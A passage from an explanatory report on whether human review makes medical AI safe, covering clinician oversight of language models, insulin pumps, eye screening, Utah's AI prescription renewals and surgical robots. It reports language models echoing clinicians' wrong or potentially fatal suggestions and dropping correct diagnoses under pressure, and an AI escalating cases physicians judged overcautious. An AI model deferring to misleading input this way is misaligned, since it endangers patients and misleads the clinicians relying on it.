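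The misleading notes also proposed next steps that could injure the patient. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in its 20 runs, compared with 11% for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. A doctor whose own bad idea is repeated to her as an independent opinion is less likely to catch it than if she had never asked the model.

Everett and colleagues saw signs that real clinicians' diagnoses influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician answered first, and in 3% when the AI went first.

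Arguing with the model is no safer. When Lopez and colleagues presented a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 set to reason for longer did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted only about 27% of valid corrections. A clinician therefore learns little from whether the model changes its answer, so her decision to override it should take effect without the software's agreement.

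### Too little time, and too little practice

The clinicians in these experiments had much more time than many reviewers would have in practice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a case took ten to twelve minutes on average. The doctor in the earlier example, who has 120 outputs to approve in an hour, has 30 seconds for each. She could perhaps spot an obviously wrong dose but could hardly work out what was missing from a treatment plan, so her c would probably be well below anything measured in a trial.

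Using AI can also take longer. According to Bokov and colleagues, physicians in a 2025 trial made better treatment decisions with GPT-4 but needed more time. AI seems more likely to save time when the clinician is checking records against a list of rules. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study of screening cancer patients for trials, in which people working with AI were as accurate as people reading the charts by hand, and much faster.

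Loss of skill could lower c over the years. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible polyps on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres started using such a system and some after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

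If that fall was due to the AI, doctors who had got used to its help were missing growths they would once have found. But nobody assigned the colonoscopies at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. The doctors were also experienced, so the study provides no direct evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill. It also doesn't show that patients did worse overall, because doctors may have found more adenomas in the colonoscopies where they did use the AI.

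Clinicians could also learn from using AI if they find out whether they or the AI were right. A radiologist who never hears the biopsy result, for example, has no obvious way to learn when to trust the machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. Explanations from the AI were associated with better combined performance when participants learned the outcomes of their decisions, and with worse performance when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause.

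### What written cases and chat windows leave out

The experiments with physicians all used written cases, which probably understates what a clinician contributes. A clinician reading a case can't notice that the patient looks much sicker than his blood tests suggest, or ask his daughter whether he has been taking his tablets. On the other hand, nobody interrupts her, and she knows that somebody will mark her answer.

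Many of the experiments also tested something other than review. In *NOHARM*, for example, the physician wrote her own plan with a chatbot available, and some physicians with access never used it. A reviewer in a hospital would more likely see a finished order and have to approve, change or reject it. She might accept more of the machine's advice, both good and bad, because agreeing would take one click. The experiments therefore don't directly measure c and h for the approval step that the AMA and others defend.

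Scores on written cases also don't measure what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that researchers usually judged success by short-term task performance, and the Kenyan trial showed that decisions that look better may not make patients healthier.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that companies and officials use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without saying what the human achieves. They recommend asking what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it. A hospital that records the machine's outputs before clinicians change them could answer these questions by checking a sample of changed and unchanged outputs and estimating p, c and h for its own staff and software.

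### Review formats that did better

Researchers disagree about whether a clinician should see the machine's answer before forming her own. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found larger benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they made their own judgment first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did no better overall, but they scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

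Huang and colleagues showed PULSE's output alongside the case to another three junior specialists and three residents. The best specialist scored 59.8% and the best resident 62.2%, both above PULSE's 57.3%. None of the five who saw the output after the case had beaten PULSE. Scores also varied more among the six who saw the two together, with one specialist at 45.1%.

Six physicians saw PULSE's output alongside the case. Depending on the physician, they were right and PULSE wrong in 3.7% to 17.1% of cases, and the reverse happened in 7.3% to 24.4%. Physicians whose first figure was larger did better than PULSE alone, and the others did worse. The six scored better than the physicians who saw the output afterwards, but this doesn't show that the format caused the difference, because the group was small and the two groups were different people. A hospital would be wrong to assume that the same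 review step works equally well for every physician.

Clinicians who saw PULSE's output after forming their own opinion mostly ended up agreeing with it. That raised their scores, but it also meant they could add little when PULSE was wrong. A clinician who sees the output early may never form her own opinion. A hospital that wants the best average result from a good machine may prefer to show the output early, while one that mainly fears rare failures has more reason to ask for the clinician's opinion first.

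The evidence is more consistent about what information the machine should be given. Lopez and colleagues recommend that models that are easily swayed by clinicians produce their own list of diagnoses before anyone enters a human opinion. If the clinician's opinion must be included, it helps to add that she is not confident in it. In the three models they tested, this recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs worked better against dangerous suggestions. It cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32% to 5% on average across all the models, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

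Showing clinicians the AI's confidence can help if it indicates how likely the AI is to be right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a non-medical experiment with several AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time. People were more likely to beat both their own unaided score and the AI's when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. Rajpurkar would go further and let AI read the cases it is confident about, leave the rest to clinicians, and show clinicians its advice only when they are unsure. This is a form of deferral, so it has the problem described earlier, that clinicians may read something into the AI not giving an answer.

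The reviewer could also be another machine. Wu and colleagues had language models check each other's treatment plans, and a model from a different company generally reviewed a plan better than the model that wrote it. The gain averaged 2.6 points and depended on a strong model making the final decision. A second model doesn't get tired and can read every output in full, but like the first, it can't visit the patient.

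A hospital could have the clinician and the machine answer separately and send only their disagreements to a second clinician. Suppose the question is whether an X-ray shows a fracture, yes or no, and that the machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and the clinician in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 5 cases and they disagree in 140. The machine is right in 95 of those 140, so a second clinician who always sided with the first would leave 100 errors in total, twice as many as the machine makes alone. If she judged 90% of the disagreements correctly, the total would be 19, made up of 14 she misjudged and the 5 she never saw because the first clinician and the machine gave the same wrong answer.

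In practice, the machine and the first clinician would probably miss the same faint fractures. If they were both wrong in 30 cases, they would disagree in only 90, and the second clinician would leave 9 errors on top of the 30 that never reached her. The total of 39 is still better than the machine's 50, but most of the benefit is gone. Showing the first clinician the machine's answer before she gives her own, or feeding her notes to the machine, would make their errors more alike and raise the total further.

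## Results from systems that already act without case-by-case approval

In the experiments on review, nobody treated a patient based on the machine's answer alone. Some machines have acted without case-by-case approval for years, and their results are a more direct test of whether this is safe. The care a patient would otherwise get matters as much as the machine's error rate, since the patient may be better off with a machine that sometimes errs than with an expert who comes too late or not at all.

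### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless an electric shock restores the rhythm. With an automated external defibrillator, a bystander sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the device analyzes the heart rhythm to determine whether a shock could help. On most models the bystander then presses a button to give the shock, while some models give it automatically. The bystander can refuse to press the button, but can't order a shock for a rhythm the device has classified as unsuitable. The device doesn't do other parts of the treatment, such as choosing drugs or finding the cause.

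Valenzuela and colleagues (2000), in *Outcomes of Rapid Defibrillation by Security Officers after Cardiac Arrest in Casinos*, followed 105 people with ventricular fibrillation, of whom 53% survived to leave hospital. When somebody saw the collapse, 74% of patients shocked within three minutes survived, compared with 49% of those shocked later. Paramedics took almost ten minutes on average to arrive, so many of these patients would have died if an expert had been required to approve each shock.

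Casinos have many cameras and staff, and the delays were not randomly assigned. But a randomised trial by Hallstrom and colleagues (2004), *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, supports the same conclusion. In that trial, 15 of 107 patients survived where volunteers had learned only cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), compared with 30 of 128 where volunteers also had defibrillators.

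### How a closed-loop insulin pump works

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. A closed-loop system supplies it using a glucose sensor under the skin, an algorithm that often runs on a phone, and a pump. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these systems, the algorithm adjusts the insulin every 5 to 10 minutes. Many systems use model predictive control, which forecasts glucose from recent readings and insulin doses, then chooses the dose that should bring glucose to the target.

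In the earlier invented example, lowering a patient's glucose from 14 mmol/L to 8 took 3 units of insulin. Suppose 2 units from an earlier dose are still active. A predictive algorithm would forecast that these will lower the glucose to 10 and calculate that only 1 more unit is needed. The pump would deliver part of that unit, and the algorithm would recalculate from a new reading a few minutes later. If the patient turned out to be unusually sensitive to insulin, the glucose would fall faster than forecast and the pump would reduce delivery. Because each dose is small, a wrong forecast usually does little harm before the next reading reveals the error.

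Nearly all commercial automated insulin delivery systems are hybrids. The algorithm controls the background insulin and makes corrections, but the wearer has to announce meals. Built-in limits cap how much insulin the algorithm can deliver. The wearer or a parent can step in at any time, and the clinician sets up the treatment and reviews it at appointments.

Researchers usually measure time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. Users of the iLet pump enter only whether a meal is smaller than usual, usual or larger. In its main trial, participants spent 65% of the time in range, compared with 54% in the control group, according to *Closed-loop systems*. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten randomised trials, with 786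 adults in total, and found that time in range rose by 22 points, or more than five hours a day. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* reports a hospital pilot trial with 49 surgical patients. Time in range was 76% with a closed loop and 61% with an ordinary pump, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

These trials compare automated dosing with ordinary treatment. They leave open how much the wearer's remaining input contributes.

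### Does the wearer's input help?

Injected insulin acts more slowly than food raises glucose, so a pump that doses only after lunch has raised glucose delivers the insulin late, even though the wearer knew about the meal beforehand.

But wearers are poor at estimating the carbohydrate in their meals. Laesser, Piazza and colleagues (2024), in *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, gave young people with type 1 diabetes a picture quiz on food. Their carbohydrate estimates were off by 51% on average, and they mostly guessed too low. Adults may guess too high. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* cites a study in which 82% of adults with diabetes overestimated the carbohydrate in foods they often ate, by 40% on average.

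The table compares three randomised trials that varied how much information wearers gave the same system. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports the second, and *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results of the third.

| Trial | Participants | Less input | Time in range | More input | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
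| SMASH (Laesser and colleagues) | 43, aged 12 to 20 | Choose a meal-size icon | 69.9% | Count carbohydrates | 70.7% |
| MiniMed 780G pump | Adolescents | Choose one of three fixed amounts | 73.5% | Count carbohydrates | 80.3% |
| CLOSE-IT (Lal and colleagues) | Adults, aged 18 to 70 | Announce nothing | 66% | Announce meals | 69% |

In SMASH, carbohydrate counting made almost no difference. The result was well within the 5-percentage-point loss the researchers had set as acceptable. When participants only chose an icon, the pump gave about 3 units a day more background insulin, so the algorithm apparently made up for the vaguer information.

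Counting made a larger difference with the MiniMed pump, almost 7 points, or more than an hour and a half a day. The participants also differed, which could explain some of the gap, but the algorithm probably matters too. In *The CRUMB study*, 20 young people ate small breakfasts that weren't entered into their pumps, and glucose peaked lower with the MiniMed's algorithm than with one from another manufacturer, Tandem. A hospital therefore can't assume that the wearer's input matters equally on every device.

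CLOSE-IT removed all meal announcements for 12 weeks, using open-source software that people with diabetes developed. Time in range was slightly lower without announcements, and the trial met its criterion for non-inferiority. But the confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.2 percentage points worse to 1.7 points better, and a 6.2-point drop would mean nearly an hour and a half less time in range each day. Dana Lewis, who co-wrote the review, belongs to OpenAPS, the project that developed the algorithm.

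Lal and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no regulator had cleared a commercial system for use without meal announcements. In October, Isaacs (2026) wrote in *Diabetes Dialogue* that automated systems still relied on announcements of meals and exercise. Manufacturers are trying to remove the need for announcements. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes encouraging first results from an early trial in 24 adults that tested whether announcements could be optional with Medtronic's Vivera algorithm. Insulet is enrolling up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes in a trial of a fully closed loop and plans to apply for US clearance in 2027.

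Patients who find diabetes hardest to manage may benefit most from a pump that needs no input from them. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used a fully closed loop and ordinary insulin treatment for 20 days each. Their glucose was in the target range 53% of the time with the closed loop, compared with 38% with ordinary treatment. One patient had a severe episode of low glucose during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running. A single episode is weak evidence, but it suggests that periods when the automation is off need as much attention as the algorithm itself.

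### What happens when the wearer steps in

Wearers of the CamAPS FX system can select "Boost", which raises insulin delivery by about 35%, or "Ease-off", which lowers it. The algorithm keeps responding to the sensor in both modes, and Boost ends by itself once glucose reaches the target.

In *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″*, Royston, Bergford and colleagues (2024) analysed a year of data from 7,464 users. The typical user's glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L for 0.0% of the time with Boost on, 7.0% with Ease-off on and 2.1% with neither. Low glucose was less common with extra insulin and more common with reduced insulin, the reverse of insulin's usual effect, because people switched Boost on when their glucose was already high, at an average of 12.7 mmol/L, and Ease-off when they had reason to expect a low, for example before exercise. The figures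 therefore reflect when people used each option more than the effect it had.

*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) makes a somewhat better comparison by looking at whole days. Its 76 participants spent 3.2% of the time below 3.9 mmol/L on days with Boost and 3.3% on days without. This is reassuring because whole-day figures include lows that came hours after Boost ended, unless they came after midnight. Both studies come from the Cambridge group behind the algorithm, and neither assigned Boost at random.

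Royston and colleagues found one episode of severe low blood glucose with Boost on. The user had given too large a manual correction shortly before starting Boost. A manual correction is a fixed dose that depends on the wearer's settings and timing, while Boost lets the algorithm keep adjusting as new readings arrive. Where possible, it seems safer to let people guide the algorithm than to make them bypass it.

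Some wearers need more control than designers give them. One pump's built-in limits, which nobody can switch off, often leave glucose too high after meals in pregnancy. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an expert statement, suggests entering 10% to 70% more carbohydrate than the woman plans to eat, so that this pump gives enough insulin. Other wearers may also enter extra carbohydrate. In *Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?*, people entered about 230 g of carbohydrate a day into their pumps after six months but recorded only 184 g in their food diaries. They may have entered too much in the pump or left snacks out of the diary. If the pump entries were too high, a clinician reading them would overestimate what these people ate.

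Glucose control can also suffer when the algorithm lacks information. In *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, an interview study, people who took the pump off to exercise, or who ate during exercise without entering the food, had high glucose afterwards. Several wanted a better manual override for unusual situations.

### Screening the eyes of people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices, so patients need regular eye examinations. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, lets a primary care clinic do the first check without an eye specialist. A staff member photographs the eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. It is not authorised to treat anyone or rule out other eye diseases. Nobody has to check the patients it clears.

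Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics for *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. It detected 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 91% of those without it. At those rates, in a hypothetical clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would miss 26 people and refer about 70 unnecessarily.

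How serious it is to miss 26 of 200 depends on how many patients would have seen a specialist otherwise. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 164 people aged 8 to 21. Everyone offered the AI examination during a diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those sent to an eye specialist in the usual way had their examination within six months.

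If only 22% of patients turned up, a specialist who made no mistakes could find at most about 22% of the disease. Software that caught 87% would find about four times as much. This is a rough calculation because the two trials involved different patients. Detection also helps patients only if they get follow-up care, and in the trial by Wolf and colleagues only 64% of the patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist.

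### Normal scans and second readers

Some software reports the X-rays it judges normal without a radiologist and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran such software on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal scans, reducing radiologists' reading by about 8%, but would also have wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal scans.

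The software caught 99.1% of abnormal scans, far more than the radiologists' original reports had. But it would have cleared 130 scans, and 10 of those, or one in 13, were abnormal. The researchers classed only one of the ten as critical. Most of these hospital patients had something wrong with them. Where most scans are normal, the software could save much more work, and a smaller share of the scans it cleared would probably be abnormal.

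Breast screening has stronger evidence, but only for replacing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in much of Europe. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system assess mammograms from 55,581 women. The two radiologists together detected 250 cancers, one radiologist plus the AI detected 261, and the AI alone detected 246. Radiologists still decided which women to call back, so the AI-alone result doesn't show what would happen if nobody reviewed the scans it flagged.

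Those counts leave out cancers that every reader misses. The Swedish MASAI trial addressed this by recording interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. It randomised more than 105,000 women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI decided whether one or two should read the scan. AI cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the reduced workload did not lead to more missed cancers. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that AI can safely read some mammograms alone.

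### Insulin instructions for people who inject

Some newer software adjusts insulin doses for people without a pump by telling them how much to inject. No clinician approves each dose, but patients can refuse one they think is wrong.

UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared its system, which it describes as the first medical device software with a language model that deals directly with patients. The system adjusts insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes, working toward a target and within limits that a physician approves in advance. This arrangement resembles what Liu and Liu call bounded delegated action. Hindustan Times adds that the system may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

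UpDoc said four health systems had begun using the product, but its announcement included no results for patients. In September, UpDoc announced that ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system.

MODI, an app that the FDA cleared the same month, requires even less from the clinician. Its manufacturer, DreaMed (2026), says that providers need not set the initial doses or approve any recommendation. A clinician who has set limits for UpDoc has considered what dose would be dangerous for that patient, whereas MODI's algorithm recommends doses without that judgment.

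A small trial of a different algorithm suggests that dosing software may improve blood sugar control. UVA Health's *New Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* reports that 30 people adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks, either on the algorithm's weekly advice or by checking their own blood sugar. The share of time their blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 54% to 75% with the algorithm and from 50% to 55% without it. The algorithm group also used a continuous glucose monitor, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the readings rather than from the advice.

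### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The patient picks a drug and answers questions, and the AI either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the service covers 190 common drugs and also excludes injectables. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically forbid AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

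In the pilot, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and after that the AI renews drugs in that class by itself. It can still escalate cases to a doctor, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026).

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the physicians considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

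For every 1,000 requests, that means about 720 recommended renewals. Physicians accepted 655 of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. Without review, those 65 would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Many would probably have been harmless, since the missing result might have been normal. But some patients may have needed a different dose, and the figures don't show how many.

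The physicians' agreement is also a weak test of safety. They judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered and knew what it had recommended, so automation bias may have raised the 91%. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might not have known to ask either. Most importantly, a physician reviewed every case, so these results don't directly measure how patients fare once the AI acts alone.

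A review of 250 renewals would usually miss a dangerous mistake that the AI makes once per 1,000 renewals, because the chance that none of the 250 contains such a mistake is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78%. Even at 12 dangerous mistakes per 1,000, there is a 5% chance of seeing none. Finding none in 250 can therefore rule out a very bad system, but not one that would injure many patients across a whole state. Withdrawing review gradually, from every case to a random sample, would let the state keep looking for rare mistakes while giving physicians most of their time back.

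Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. It argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the drug still works. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, which answers the objection only for the first phase. In *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that a vendor might later change an accepted tool without the same scrutiny. She also said the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, though the company has malpractice insurance covering the AI.

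Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico, according to Becker's, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company's evidence included a 99.2% match with physicians' treatment plans in 500 urgent care cases, but those cases involved a different task from the pilot's, and the company reviewed them itself. A fairer argument for the pilot is that some patients run out of blood pressure tablets because they can't get an appointment. To test whether the AI helps, Utah would need to compare missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions among patients who used it and similar patients who did not.

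Utah has since allowed other pilots. Mesko describes one by August AI, which also renews prescriptions, and says the system is designed to detect cases that need a person.

### Better diagnoses without better outcomes

Agreement with physicians cannot replace such a comparison. In the Kenyan trial described earlier, AI advice to clinicians improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

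An earlier study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, found a similar pattern and offers some clues to the reason. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. The tool checked clinicians' notes as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they still made every decision. Physicians who read the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI supplied the model, and several of its employees co-wrote the study.

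At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even perfect care could have lowered the rate by only 4.3 percentage points, because most patients recovered either way. The tool prevented one diagnostic error about every 18 visits, but many of those errors may have involved illnesses that got better by themselves. Others could have caused harm months after the follow-up call.

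If a 16% reduction in diagnostic errors can leave patients' recovery almost unchanged, Utah can't infer from 91% agreement that its patients are doing well. Accuracy may still be useful, and a larger study might detect a small benefit.

### What the successes have in common

The systems with good evidence all have narrow tasks. A defibrillator decides whether to give a shock, a closed-loop pump decides how much of one hormone to give, and IDx-DR decides whether a patient should see a specialist. Each task also has a measurable result, such as survival, time in range or disease confirmed by a specialist.

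Fewer of these systems get fast feedback. A pump's readings show within minutes whether its last dose was wrong, but a patient whose eye disease the software missed may wait a year for the next test. That delay is tolerable in screening because the disease usually develops slowly. Delay is riskier with prescription renewals because a drug can damage the kidneys for months before a blood test shows it. Utah could shorten that wait by requiring a recent blood test before the AI renews such drugs.

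Each system also has a fallback. Bystanders can continue CPR until the ambulance comes, someone whose insulin pump fails can inject insulin, and a clinic whose software can't read a photograph can send the patient to a specialist.

These four features come from systems that worked, so a system with all four could still be unsafe. They help explain why success with insulin doesn't carry over easily to surgery. A robot sewing up an artery has a narrow task and can detect within seconds whether a stitch has held, but its fallback is a surgeon who may have only seconds to take over.

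## Can a surgeon take over from an autonomous or remote robot in time?

The surgeon in the artery example stands beside the patient and watches a robot that sews by itself. In telesurgery, the surgeon operates over a network from another building or city, and the robot usually has no autonomy. She moves a pair of hand controls and the instruments in the operating room copy her movements, so she is in control throughout and doesn't have to take over from the robot.

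This is true even of some robots that look independent. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes operations in 2026 in which surgeons remotely controlled human-shaped robots. The team is still trying to shorten the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's.

A remote surgical robot needs some autonomy for when the surgeon's commands arrive late or stop. If the connection drops while the robot is gripping a blood vessel, it has to respond without the surgeon, even if only by keeping still. *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review from October 2026, predicts that remote surgeons will delegate more than this over time, assigning tasks to the robot, watching, and stepping in when it strays from the plan. They would then have to notice the robot's mistakes and correct them over a delayed connection.

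### What robots have done by themselves

In ordinary practice, the surgeon still moves nearly every instrument, and Lee and colleagues note that the FDA therefore prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices." They placed 42 of the 49 robots they surveyed at level 1. They found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49, including all three level 3 robots.

A few machines treat patients without a surgeon working the controls. One robot on Lee and colleagues' list removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. *Surgery 4.0* adds radiosurgery, in which a robot delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a robot that drills the jaw and places dental implants by itself, using an infrared camera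 to track small movements of the patient's head.

Surgeons use robots more cautiously in spinal surgery. According to *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, most established systems hold or guide an instrument while the surgeon does the drilling. A research robot has cut away part of a vertebra by itself, but only in cadavers.

Many of these tasks involve bone, which keeps its shape while the robot works. The bowel, gallbladder and arteries stretch, slip and bleed, and the evidence for autonomous surgery on them comes mostly from animals.

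The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two ends of bowel together by itself, but a person must first approve its plan, according to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*. In a study of keyhole operations on four live pigs, published in 2022, STAR spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. But *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in live animals it placed only 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. At that rate, about seven stitches in a join of 20 would need another try. Each retry can leave an extra needle hole, which may do little harm in bowel but could bleed in an artery.

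In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on a longer task, the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal. In this stage, the surgeon clips shut the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies the gallbladder, then cuts them. The robot completed the stage on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training, and no surgeon intervened.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, reports that the robot still paused for routine help from a person, who loaded clips and swapped tools. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. The researchers had altered its instruments for this test so that they made the surgical movements without cutting anything, which let the surgeon work on the same tissue.

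Every three seconds, the system's planning model uses the latest camera images to generate an instruction in ordinary language, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If the planner detects a mistake, it sends a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the robot learned to recover through training in which people deliberately put it in bad positions, for example with a missed grasp, and then showed it how to continue.

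The robot needed this training because, on the test gallbladders, it aimed a clip at both tubes at once, overshot a target and failed to grab the gallbladder. It corrected itself each time. Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* reports an average of six corrections in a procedure of about five minutes.

Recovering from failures matters more as an operation gets longer. The clipping and cutting stage has 17 steps. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and any failure ruined the operation, the robot would finish 84% of operations (0.99¹⁷). If it could recover from nine out of ten failures, it would finish 98%.

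Eight successes in eight attempts also don't rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The researchers had taken the gallbladders out of the pigs, so there was no breathing motion or bleeding. The robot coped when they used red dye to imitate the appearance of blood, but real bleeding can continue until somebody closes the vessel. Other groups can now try the same task using *ImitateCholec*, a public collection of more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 procedures on pig tissue.

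### Remote surgeons in a randomised trial

Telesurgery has much better evidence in people. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, ran what they describe as the first randomised trial. They assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to either a local surgeon or a surgeon 1,000 to 2,800 km away. Both groups of surgeons used the same kind of robot to remove the prostate or part of a kidney. Nine patients withdrew, mostly because they lacked confidence in the Chinese-made robot or in telesurgery.

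The table covers the patients who had the operation.

| Result | Remote surgeon | Local surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32 | 31 |
| Conversions to another method during surgery | 0 | 0 |
| Median operating time | 152 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Median blood loss | 50 mL | 50 mL |
| Serious complications | 1 | 0 |
| Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 1 | 5 |

The one serious complication was a heart attack, which Wang and colleagues did not consider directly related to the surgery. The differences in operating time and in cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue could easily be due to chance. The only failure was in the local group, where equipment crushed a cable before the anaesthetic and the patient had to wait three days.

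The network was fast, taking an average of 20 to 48 milliseconds to carry a signal to the other hospital and back, depending on the route. The delay was longest on the longest route, from Beijing to Urumqi.

Surgeons usually face more delay than this, because the cameras, computers and screens add their own. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists earlier groups of patients, with total delays of about 31 to 176 milliseconds. Distance is a poor guide to the total. The delay was 176 milliseconds in a group of 29 patients whose surgeon was typically less than 200 km away, and 171 milliseconds in a group of six whose surgeon was 3,000 km away.

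The trial is good evidence that experienced surgeons can do these operations remotely over an excellent connection. Each surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, and the hospitals had dedicated lines with a back-up. A small hospital with an ordinary connection might do worse. The surgical teams also judged their own success, although against criteria set in advance, and some of the researchers worked for the robot's manufacturer.

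The trial provides much less evidence about takeover. Every remote operation had a second console in the patient's operating room, from which a local surgeon could finish the operation. Wang and colleagues describe the switch as potentially rapid, but no patient needed it, so they could not time one in an emergency. With no switches in 32 operations, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, a hospital that did 300 remote operations a year would need the local surgeon about 27 times.

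### How far the tool moves before the surgeon can stop it

Whether a surgeon can prevent an injury depends on a simple comparison of times. Let N be the network's round trip, R the time she takes to recognise that something is wrong, A the time she takes to react, and I the time from the start of the error to the injury. She can prevent the injury only if:

N + R + A < I

The full round-trip delay reduces the time a remote surgeon has to react, because the picture has to reach her and her command has to travel back. Any time the robot takes to stop would reduce it further.

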